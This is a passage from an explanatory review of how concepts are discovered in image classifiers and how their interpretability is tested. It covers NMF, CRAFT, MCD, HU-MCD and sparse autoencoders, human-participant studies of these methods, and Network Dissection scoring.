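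Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of factorising the activations, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Reconstructions from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that capture as much variation as possible, preserved the model's predictions best. NMF came close, though it fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and k-means did worst. But people found PCA's concepts the hardest to interpret, so a method that aims for accurate reconstruction may produce concepts that are hard to understand.

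### CRAFT and the choice of layer

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) keeps NMF but returns to using pieces of photos. It uses rectangular crops, enlarged to full size, instead of segments with grey padding. These inputs are less artificial because many classifiers are trained on crops. A crop ignores the outlines of objects and may contain a wheel, some asphalt and a kerb, but this does less harm than it would in ACE because NMF can assign several concepts to one crop.

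CRAFT also selects photos by the class the model predicted, not by their true label, so that the model's mistakes are included. In one example, a network classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt", which is common in photos of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow.

Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as separate concepts. This seems to conflict with the factorisation above, which puts activations from all positions into one matrix and uses the same directions for all of them. Their objection to fixing a single layer in advance is stronger. A classifier has to bring pictures of the same class together by its final layer, and different concepts blend as it does so. A cluster that looks incoherent at a late layer may combine several concepts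 that are clear at an earlier layer.

CRAFT can therefore split concepts recursively. When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This can divide one concept for the class "parachute" into several sub-concepts. Splitting helps with consistency, but it also lengthens the list of concepts, and the procedure doesn't ensure that the new ones differ in a way that matters to the prediction. Applied to "ocean surface", it might produce the same wavy, calm and shiny versions that looked like duplicates in ACE.

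To estimate importance, CRAFT replaces TCAV's tiny steps with large changes. It multiplies each concept's score by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the model's output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variation in the output that remains, on average, when the other concepts stay fixed and only concept $i$ varies. The index includes effects that depend on combinations of concepts.

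The index still doesn't measure necessity. In the earlier example of a model that recognises a police van by its logo or its lettering, suppose the output equals the larger of their two multipliers. The output then has a variance of 1/18, and varying the logo alone leaves an average variance of 1/30, so the logo's index is 0.6. The lettering also has an index of 0.6, although neither concept is necessary.

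Another weakness of NMF is that its solution is generally not unique. The algorithm finds a local optimum, so two runs with different starting points may return different concepts that reconstruct the activations about equally well. Researchers still use it. The model in *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), for example, begins with NMF in the style of CRAFT, then classifies each image with a second network that works on a graph of the discovered concepts.

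### Subspaces and a completeness relation

MCD (Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery), the method of Vielhaben and colleagues, groups activation vectors that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, so two wheel patches can be grouped together even if they are far apart in feature space. It uses sparse subspace clustering, which tries to write each vector as a combination of as few others as possible. Vectors in the same subspace can be written in terms of one another, so the algorithm links them and then divides the resulting graph into groups. PCA then finds directions that span each group, and these define the concept's subspace.

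The concepts rarely fill the whole feature space, so MCD adds a final subspace, perpendicular to all of them, for whatever is left over. With this subspace included, the contributions to the class score add up as follows:

$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_l \phi^l \cdot w$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation vector, $\phi^l$ is its part in subspace $l$, and $w$ is the vector of class weights. The equation leaves out the score's constant term. For one police van photo, the first concept appeared to show windows and livery, the second livery, and the others blue lights, a building and tyres. The first two contributed most of the score, and only the leftover part, which mainly covered the background, contributed negatively.

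Vielhaben and colleagues call the equation a completeness relation and regard it as a guarantee that the concepts relate to the model's actual reasoning. The relation ensures that the sum accounts for the whole score, but it doesn't show that the division into concepts is a good one. The sum would also be correct for randomly chosen, non-overlapping subspaces, because the leftover subspace absorbs everything the concepts miss.

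Their completeness score is more informative, because it measures how much falls outside the concepts:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}$$

The vector $w^{\perp}$ is the part of the class weights that lies in the leftover subspace. If $w$ has length 5 and $w^{\perp}$ has length 3, then $\eta$ is 1 − 9/25, or 0.64. In their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues chose the number of concepts so that $\eta$ reached 0.5. This score depends only on the model's weights, whereas the one Yeh and colleagues proposed depends on accuracy, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

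They also compared MCD with a version of ICE and found that the ICE version usually put an entire object into one concept. But this version used PCA, which makes the concept directions perpendicular, while Zhang and colleagues, who invented ICE, had recommended NMF. The result is therefore better evidence about perpendicular directions than about ICE as they would use it.

MCD deliberately has no step that promotes understandability. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that pushing the explanation of a trained model towards readable concepts can make the model appear more interpretable than it is. This is a serious objection to any method that adjusts its concepts for human readers, including ACE. But following it strictly may produce explanations that are of little use. MCD's concept maps have the coarse grid of the network's last layer, so they appear as blocks that cut across objects, and Grobrügge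 and colleagues found that people struggled to tell one MCD concept from another.

### Regions learned from human annotations

Grobrügge and colleagues tried to make the concepts understandable while keeping the completeness relation. Their method, HU-MCD (Human-Understandable MCD, 2025), takes its regions from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model trained on human-annotated masks. It processes 400 photos per class, uses the finest division SAM offers, and ignores regions that cover less than 1% of a photo.

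To avoid grey padding, HU-MCD passes the photo and the region's mask through the network together. After each layer, it discards the activations that depend only on hidden pixels. The mask's edges are difficult because filters there cover both visible and hidden pixels. The usual remedy is to fill a border around the region with averages of the neighbouring visible pixels, but around a tightly cut tyre this could blur away the shape.

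HU-MCD instead applies the mask only after the first layer has processed the whole photo. In ResNet50, the classifier that Grobrügge and colleagues used, the first layer's filters are seven pixels wide, so a thin band of the surroundings gets through. When the region is the background behind an object, this band could reveal the object's outline. They therefore shrink the mask by the filter's width if it covers more than a quarter of the photo. They describe the arrangement as pragmatic, not flawless.

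The remaining steps follow MCD, except that the number of clusters equals the average number of regions per photo. This adapts to the class better than a fixed 25 does, but it can make the concepts less consistent. If the average photo has 12 regions, for example, 12 clusters have to cover everything in 400 photos, including things that appear in only some of them.

Participants in Grobrügge and colleagues' study found HU-MCD's concepts easier to recognise and tell apart than those of ACE or MCD. The concepts also weren't limited to parts of the object. One concept for the class "tailed frog" was human hands, which suggests that the classifier may be using an accidental feature of the photos. The drawback is that the regions don't depend on the classifier, which was also one of the complaints about ACE. They follow the boundaries that people would draw, so a cue without a boundary, such as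 a colour cast over the whole picture, might never get its own region.

### Similarity for the network and for people

HU-MCD changes the regions that are clustered, but the clusters still depend on the network's activations, as in ACE and MCD. ACE relied on earlier research that found that distances in the late layers of ImageNet classifiers match human judgements of similarity well. That agreement holds overall but doesn't guarantee that each cluster will make sense to a person.

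We should expect some mismatches between what is close together in a classifier's layers and what looks similar to a person, because the classifier is trained only to separate classes. A late layer may place wheels and police logos close together if both are evidence for the same class. The network may also separate calm water from choppy water, which a person would call the same thing, if each tends to surround a different kind of ship.

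An incoherent cluster may therefore come from a segmentation or clustering error, or it may be a real grouping that the network uses but people don't. Ghorbani and colleagues and Grobrügge and colleagues both mention these possibilities, but neither group's method can distinguish between them. The difference matters because an error calls for a better algorithm, whereas removing a real but unfamiliar grouping makes the explanation less faithful.

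*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) starts with words instead. A vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, proposes concepts in ordinary language. Training rewards concepts that describe a picture well and distinguish it from other pictures. Anyone can read the resulting concepts, and rewarding distinctiveness encourages specific ones. But the concepts describe the pictures, so whether a separately trained classifier relies on them remains an open question.

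### What sparse autoencoders are trained to do

By 2025 and 2026, sparse autoencoders had become a popular way of discovering concepts in vision models, particularly in vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of square patches. An SAE needs no segments and can learn one dictionary for a whole collection instead of a separate list for each class. In the basic version, training minimises

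$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $x$ is an activation vector, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths of the dictionary items in use. The number $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. As Klotz and colleagues explain, the many variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. JumpReLU SAEs, for example, learn a separate threshold for each item, below which it stays at zero.

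The formula has no term for human understanding, the resemblance between an item's examples, or the model's prediction. People hope that sparsity will produce the first two, because an item that is rarely active may stand for one recognisable thing, but sometimes sparsity merges two recognisable things into one item. Suppose the police logo and light bar, which always appear together, have perpendicular directions of length 1 and a strength of 1 each. Two separate items give a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. One merged item of length 1, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and gives a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$, so training favours the merged item.

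Sparsity can also leave gaps in a concept. Klotz and colleagues describe "feature absorption", in which a general item stops responding in cases that a more specialised item covers. A "wheel" item might stay at zero for the wheels of police vans because a "police van wheel" item already accounts for them, and sparsity favours using one item over two. The pictures that do activate "wheel" would all show wheels, so the concept would look perfectly consistent, even though a zero would not reliably mean that no wheel was present.

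The training objective has even less to do with necessity. The reconstruction term treats errors in all directions alike. An error of length 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss whether it lies in a direction that doesn't affect the class score or in one that the classifier multiplies by 50, where it would shift the score by 5. An SAE can therefore use many items to represent variation that doesn't affect the prediction and lose a small difference that decides it. Researchers also often train SAEs on general-purpose models such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. These models make no class prediction for a concept to be necessary for until someone adds a classification task.

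Researchers supply meaning and importance in separate steps after training. *ConceptScope* has a multimodal language model describe each item, and estimates its relevance to a class by masking parts of pictures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) had people annotate 6,600 items from all layers of three vision transformers, and used a gradient-based approximation to estimate the importance of the connections between items. The items were easier to interpret than individual neurons, but those from the middle layers, such as the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing point of a scene, were harder to understand than the rest.

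Good reconstruction offers little assurance that the items are understandable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained SAEs in 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and picture collection. The reconstructions accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations. They also used an automatic test to measure how well a short description predicts where an item responds. The average score for each combination ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, out of a maximum of 1. The scores may be low partly because the test relies on machine-written captions, which lose visual detail. But the SAE with the highest average score reconstructed the activations only slightly better than some SAEs that scored below 0.1.

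## Tests with human participants

Participant studies give the most direct evidence on three of the four requirements. Only people can determine whether a concept is understandable, and they can also judge whether its examples look alike and whether it differs from other concepts. But the studies use very different tasks, so a score of 60% may be impressive on one and close to guessing on another.

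| Task | What participants do | What a high score suggests | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | Find the one picture in six that doesn't belong | The examples resemble one another and differ from the intruder | 17% |
| Real or random | Tell a concept's segments from a random set | The group means something | 50% |
| Naming | Describe the concept in a few words | People attach the same meaning to it | No fixed level |
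| Matching | Assign a highlighted region to one of five concepts | The concepts are consistent and separable | 20% for a single choice |
| Forced choice | Pick which of two new pictures activates a unit | People know what the unit responds to | 50% in theory |
| Pointing | Click where a concept appears in a new picture | People can locate the concept | 0.5, set by the scoring rule |
| Predicting strength | Estimate how strongly a unit responds in each part of a picture | People's idea of the concept fits the unit | Correlation of 0 |
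| Predicting the output | Use concepts to work out which of four classes the model chose | People can use the explanation | 25% |

### Spotting the odd one out

The odd-one-out test comes from research on topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues showed people the most typical words of a topic together with one intruder. People can spot the intruder reliably only if the other words have something in common.

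Ghorbani and colleagues used the same idea to test ACE. Thirty participants saw six images at a time and picked the one that was conceptually different. After four practice questions, they answered 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about concepts labelled by hand in an existing image dataset. On average, they got 99% of the ACE questions and 97% of the others right.

Both results are so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have shown a difference. The difficulty also depends on the intruder. A wheel is easy to find among five patches of sky, even if the patches mix clear sky with storm clouds, but a bumper is harder to find among wheels. ACE also made the task easier by keeping only the segments nearest the centre of each cluster.

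The 97% score for hand-labelled concepts also shows a limit of such tests. People had chosen those concepts without reference to the classifier, so participants could have scored just as well if the classifier had used none of them. A high score is therefore evidence of how people see the pictures, but not of whether the model uses the concept.

### Agreeing on a name

In a second experiment, 30 participants saw two groups of four segments and chose the more meaningful group. One group came from a single ACE concept, and the other was drawn at random from the same class of photos. Participants chose the ACE concept 95.6% of the time, far above the 50% expected from guessing. However, random segments are a weak comparison, because people would often choose even a loosely related group over them.

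Participants then described the group they had chosen in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

Participants who wrote "face" and those who wrote "person" had probably noticed the same thing and differed only in how broadly they described it. Counting their answers as disagreement makes the concept look less understandable than it was. But the difference can matter to someone using the explanation, because a classifier that relies on faces may fail on a photo of a person from behind, while one that relies on the whole figure may not.

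### Matching a region to a concept

Grobrügge and colleagues gave participants a harder task, based on one Zhang and colleagues used to test ICE. Participants saw a photo with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. For a tyre on a police van, the candidates might be tyres, windows, blue lights, livery and buildings. Participants also marked which of the five concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words.

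Grobrügge and colleagues compared their own method, HU-MCD, with ACE and MCD. Each of the 41 participants answered 15 questions, one for each method in each of five classes. The researchers then converted the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent word meanings and calculated how similar the lists were.

| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
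| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable concepts with a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

HU-MCD did best on every measure, but comparing MCD with ACE is more informative about the requirements. People recognised MCD's concepts at least as often as ACE's, but were significantly worse at matching regions to MCD's concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class are often very similar. Participants' descriptions support this, since descriptions of two different MCD concepts were almost as similar (0.38) as two people's descriptions of the same one (0.41). Understandability therefore doesn't guarantee separability, because five concepts that all show the painted side of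 a van could each be easy to recognise but impossible to tell apart.

The percentages depend on how the study handled guessing. Participants could choose up to three concepts, or none. Grobrügge and colleagues treat 20% as the chance level, which is right for someone who always picks one at random. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right concept, someone who picked three at random would score 60%. The study also excluded anyone who scored below 20%, but this rule would remove someone who picked one concept at random on each of the 15 questions only about 40% of the time. These rules applied to all three methods, so they are unlikely to explain HU-MCD's large lead.

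*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) ran almost the same test with 58 people. Its method uses a language model to list visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak", and then finds the matching regions in photos. Participants correctly matched 72.13% of its concepts, compared with 58.47% of ACE's and 34.32% of MCD's. Again, MCD's concepts were more recognisable than ACE's (62.28% against 49.51%) but harder to match.

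The second study appears to replicate the first, but its p-values are puzzling. ACE's lead over MCD in matching was 24 percentage points here and 12 in the earlier, smaller study, yet the p-values were almost identical (0.028 and 0.029). For recognisability, the gap grew from 5 points to 13, but the p-value fell only from 0.38 to 0.35. Bigger gaps with more participants would normally produce much smaller p-values. Unless there is an explanation for this, the second study adds only weak support to the first.

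### Why ACE scored 99% on one test and 43% on another

Guessing accounts for almost none of the difference between ACE's scores in the two tests. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, ACE scored 0.99 in the odd-one-out test and 0.29 in the matching test.

The two studies also used different networks (Inception-V3 and ResNet50) and different classes. Ghorbani and colleagues picked 100 ImageNet classes at random, whereas Grobrügge and colleagues used ten that roughly match the categories of a smaller image dataset. Results can vary even with the same task and network, as ACE's 58% in the study by Elisha and colleagues shows, but that difference is about 15 points, much smaller than the 56-point gap between the two studies.

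The tasks probably explain more of it. Suppose ACE returned five copies of a "wheel" concept. Each copy would contain only wheels, so participants would easily find an intruder from elsewhere. In the matching test, they would have to guess between five identical candidates and would score 20%. ACE does return near-duplicates, such as its three ocean surfaces, and these lower scores on the matching test but may not lower them on the odd-one-out test.

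Matching also requires the method to assign a region in a new photo to the right concept. If the method puts a bumper in the "wheel" concept, a participant who correctly sees a bumper will get the question wrong. The odd-one-out test avoids this error because it uses segments that already belong to the concept.

Neither group tried both tasks on the same concepts, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed. But the 99% figure is not good evidence that ACE's concepts are separable from others in the same class, the comparison that matters to someone reading an explanation of that class.

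### How people beat a test without understanding the concept

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a more basic problem with the forced-choice task, which earlier researchers had used to compare networks. In this task, participants see some pictures that strongly activate a unit and some that barely activate it. They then choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly.

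As a control, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating pictures with pictures from the middle of the ranking, around number 25,000 out of 50,000. Participants can learn almost nothing from these about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Instead, 62 participants were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50, and 46 participants were right 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The 95% confidence intervals, 58.1% to 62.0% and 51.3% to 55.9%, both exclude 50%.

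The remaining clue was the set of pictures that barely activate the unit. If several of them show corn and one of the new pictures also shows corn, the other new picture is the better guess. A participant can work this out without knowing what the unit responds to.

Differences in baseline scores can change which network appears easier to understand. In a 2023 study by Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, participants scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which suggested that ResNet-50 was slightly easier to understand. Colin and colleagues subtract the scores from their control, in which ResNet-50 had the higher baseline. This leaves ResNet-50 about 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its own, so they conclude that the ranking reverses.

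However, the reversal depends on the method of correction. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. As a share of that possible gain, their scores are 57.5% and 56.9%, practically a tie. The control therefore removes the evidence for ResNet-50's lead, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

### Pointing at concepts and describing them

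Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate. They recruited about 440 people online and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their quality checks. To pass, participants had to get at least four of six practice questions right, answer all four attention checks correctly and finish in a normal amount of time.

The study covered six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on images with class labels (supervised training). The other four were foundation models. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone. All four foundation models were about the size of ViT-B, and ViT-S was smaller.

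For each model, Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a late layer. The dictionaries had 3,840 items for ViT-S and 7,680 for the other models. To choose items to test, they trained a simple classifier on each model's output and took the three items that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for each of 559 ImageNet pictures. The same item could be important for several pictures, so they ended up with between 545 and 1,305 different items per model. They left out items that responded in more than 10% of all picture patches.

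To learn about an item, participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated it, heat maps showing where in those pictures it responded, and a computer-generated picture designed to activate it as much as possible. In the first task, they saw a new picture and clicked where they expected the item to respond. In the second, they described the item in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

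Scoring a click is less simple than it sounds, because some items respond in one small spot and others across half the picture. Colin and colleagues compare the heat at the clicked point with the heat elsewhere in the picture:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the share of pixels with no more heat than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for a pixel of average heat. If 70% of pixels are below average and someone clicks on a pixel hotter than 85% of the pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3, or 0.75. A click on the hottest pixel scores 1.

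Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but it is the score for clicking on a spot of average heat. With the 70% in the example, random clicks would average only 0.40. This average tends to be lower when an item's heat is concentrated in a small area. That should lower the scores of models with concentrated items, yet those models scored highest, so it can't explain their success. It is harder to rule out that participants did well by always clicking on the main object, which works whenever the item responds there, whether or not they have understood the item.

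The descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and the parts of the nine pictures where the item responds most strongly. Descriptions of unrelated items average 0.19, and the scores in the study ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same item. The table gives each model's median for the first three measures, with pointing scores multiplied by 100, and its average confidence.

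| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Supervised | Supervised | Foundation | Foundation | Foundation | Foundation |
| Pointing | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility of descriptions | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

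All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The models ranked in a similar order on both tasks, which is reassuring because the tasks have little in common. Colin and colleagues used CLIP, one of the models tested, to score plausibility, but they got similar results when they tried six alternatives.

### How far the comparison of models can be trusted

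ViT-B is the only supervised model of its size in the study, so the main finding rests on one model's advantage over four others. ViT-S, the smaller supervised model, was less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on pointing. It lost that lead when Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against a second kind of heat map, while ViT-B stayed in first place. The pictures all came from ImageNet, which may also have favoured the supervised models, since researchers often train supervised vision transformers on ImageNet's labels.

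Another complication is that participants judged the items of a sparse autoencoder, which captures only part of what a model represents. The autoencoders for ViT-S, ViT-B and CLIP accounted for 71% to 73% of the variation in the activations, compared with 80% to 90% for the other three models, and ViT-S, ViT-B and CLIP got the three highest pointing scores. The missing part may contain the patterns that people would find hardest to understand. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality doesn't explain the scores, because the autoencoders for ViT-S and ViT-B are almost equally complete but the two models' scores differ by nearly 6 points. That difference shows that something else matters too, but it doesn't rule out an effect of reconstruction quality.

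The items also changed when Colin and colleagues retrained the autoencoders from a different random start. For DINOv2, 84% of the original items had a reasonably close match in the new dictionary, but for CLIP and DINOv3 only about half did. Limiting the analysis to items with a match changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points, so unstable items don't account for the ranking.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's understandability is unrelated to its capability, but they tested only six models, too few to support that conclusion. The correlation between plausibility and accuracy at labelling each part of a picture was −0.77, which would be strong if it held for more models, but its p-value was 0.072. Most of the other correlations with performance at classifying pictures or labelling their parts were also moderately negative. The study leaves open whether more capable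 models are harder to understand.

Two properties went along with better scores. Models whose items responded in small, well-defined areas did better at pointing (a correlation of 0.91) and had more plausible descriptions (0.99). People can tell what a small hot spot on an animal's ear refers to, but heat spread over half a landscape could refer to the grass, the light or the whole scene. People also found models easier to understand if the models grouped things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Matching people's finer judgements, such as how similar two species of butterfly look, made no clear difference.

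The study spread its responses over thousands of items, so most items got only a few. This is a good way to compare models, and a pilot study showed that testing more items gives steadier averages than repeating the same ones. But a few responses give little information about any particular item, so finding out whether people understand one "police logo" concept would require many more responses about it.

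### Feeling sure and being right

Participants were more confident about DINOv2 than about any of the other five models, with an average of 3.68 out of 5. But DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the study, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Some participants were confident in descriptions that fitted the pictures badly, and others doubted descriptions that fitted well.

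Studies that simply ask people whether a concept makes sense can miss mistaken interpretations. In *FaCT*, for example, participants rated 46 collections of pictures from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they were. The instructions warned participants against jumping to conclusions. In one example, the pictures seem to have "black" in common, but the highlighted areas cover only part of each black region, so "black" must be the wrong name. A rating alone doesn't show whether a participant noticed this kind of mismatch.

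Ratings are more useful for comparing methods when the raters don't know which method produced each example. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the researchers mixed SAE items with ordinary neurons from the same vision transformer, 640 examples per layer, and judged whether each was interpretable (yes, maybe or no) without knowing which kind it was. They then asked 16 people from outside the field to do the same, in case their own expectations had influenced their judgments. Both groups found the SAE items more interpretable in every layer. Overconfidence should affect ratings of both kinds of unit, so this is reasonable evidence that the SAE items are better than neurons, but it is weaker evidence that people understood the items correctly.

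### Predicting what an item responds to

A more demanding check is to have people predict an item's behaviour. Chiaburu and colleagues tried this in September 2026 with two SAE items, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water, from a model that had processed photos of birds. Participants saw five photos, each divided into 16 squares marked with the strength of the item's response (low, medium or high), and wrote down what they thought the item responded to. They then predicted the response in every square of ten new photos, five that strongly activated the item and five random ones.

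The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Most people had named the concepts correctly, but someone can know that an item responds to water without knowing whether it responds more strongly to ripples than to a calm surface. One participant could tell low responses to water from medium ones, but not medium from high.

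The study is too small to support conclusions about SAEs in general. It covered two items, both of which respond to familiar things and were among the most active in the dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues kept 16 of the 21 participants, removing those whose explanations of both items were missing or very vague. That may be sensible for checking an automatic score against attentive participants, which was the aim here. But the results are too generous as a measure of understandability, since some of those removed may have looked carefully and understood nothing.

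### Testing for variety as well as resemblance

In most of these tasks, a concept scores better the more alike its examples are, even when they are nearly identical. Nizan and colleagues also require variety within a concept, so they asked 32 people about both similarity and variety. Their concepts are groups of pictures related to an original picture, not explanations of a classifier, but the same questions would work for classifier explanations.

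Participants first saw each group without the original picture, and in 95% of cases they thought its members had something in common. They then named the shared idea and looked for it in the original picture, where 62% found it fully present and another 17% found it partly present or related. To check for a tendency to say yes, Nizan and colleagues sometimes substituted a random picture, and 33% still found the idea relevant. This makes the combined 79% less impressive, though it is still clearly better than the control.

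Participants judged variety by comparing each group with the results of an ordinary search for similar pictures, and they preferred the new method by 14 percentage points. When they saw three groups for the same picture, 67% said that all three showed different ideas, and 23% said that two did. This question tests separability more directly than the odd-one-out test, because the groups all come from the same picture.

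How much concept pictures should vary depends on what the model is supposed to recognise. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* and its follow-up, *When more precision is worse* (2026), examine this using scenes near railway tracks. In the follow-up, participants saw a scene an AI system had classified and five concept pictures meant to show what the system had recognised. Sometimes all five matched the scene in a feature such as how far people were from the tracks, and sometimes only two or three did. The instructions explained that concept pictures can be too similar to the scene as well as too different. If all five show people walking, the system may have learned that walking matters when only the distance from the tracks should.

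*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) describes an experiment with 60 trials, in which participants rated how well the system had done its job and named each concept. Researchers can compare the two answers to check whether someone gave a low rating because they misread the concept or because they read it correctly and disliked it.

### How many concepts people can use

A list of good concepts can still be too long. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this with 125 online participants, using concepts that already had names. Their explanations add up positive and negative points for the concepts in a photo. One explanation of "bedroom" adds 4.2 points for a bed and subtracts 1.3 for a sofa.

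Different groups of participants saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could find in a photo. A computer then used their ticks to calculate which of four classes had the highest score. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example photos for each class.

| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per photo | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
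| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present, so a familiar name like "sconce" or "ottoman" doesn't guarantee that people will recognise the thing in a photo. With longer lists, people took more time and missed more, and their predictions didn't improve. People shown example photos predicted almost as well in less time. The differences in accuracy are too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 22 to 30 points.

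Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should contain no more than 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from a separate question, in which participants saw how accurate explanations of different lengths were and chose the one they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. But participants never had to find 64 concepts in a photo, and recognition fell most between 8 and 16. So 32 is better understood as the most concepts that many people will accept, and shorter lists are easier to use. It is still far below the 660 or more concepts that some methods used at the time.

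The right number of concepts may differ for specialists. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested people with little experience of machine learning, and note that developers looking for faults might accept a longer explanation if it were more accurate. Expertise in the subject of the pictures could matter even more. A radiologist may recognise a pattern that most people would see as a grey smudge, and may object to a concept that groups two kinds of smudge with different causes. Results from members of the public looking at vans and bedrooms are therefore a poor guide to whether the people who use medical scans would understand the concepts in them.

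Tests in which people predict the model's output, like naming and matching tests, don't show that the model uses the concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues took their explanations from a separate, simpler model, which they had trained to reproduce the classifier's outputs from people's labels. They tested only photos for which both models gave the same answer. The simpler model could use "bed" to predict "bedroom" because beds and bedrooms go together in the photos, even if the classifier relied on the wallpaper.

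## Automatic scores that stand in for human judgement

Researchers who develop new SAEs have too many candidate concepts for people to judge, so they rely on scores that a computer can calculate. The participants in the study by Colin and colleagues covered only part of six SAE dictionaries. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) compared three SAE training methods on three vision models, with two picture collections and three levels of sparsity, and repeated every run three times. That makes 162 SAEs with 8,192 candidate concepts each, or about 1.3 million in total. They also used a measure of interpretability to choose their training settings, so they needed a new score for every setting they tried.

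### Overlap with labelled regions

One approach is to check how well the part of a picture where a unit responds matches regions that people have already labelled. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) does this with Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels are masks, which mark the pixels that show a concept.

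For each unit, Bau and colleagues find the level of activation that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. The positions above this level are the unit's active region. The score for unit *k* and concept *c* is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the unit's active region in picture $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the mask for the concept, and the bars denote the number of pixels. A unit counts as a detector if its score for some concept is above 0.04, and it takes the label of the concept with the highest score.

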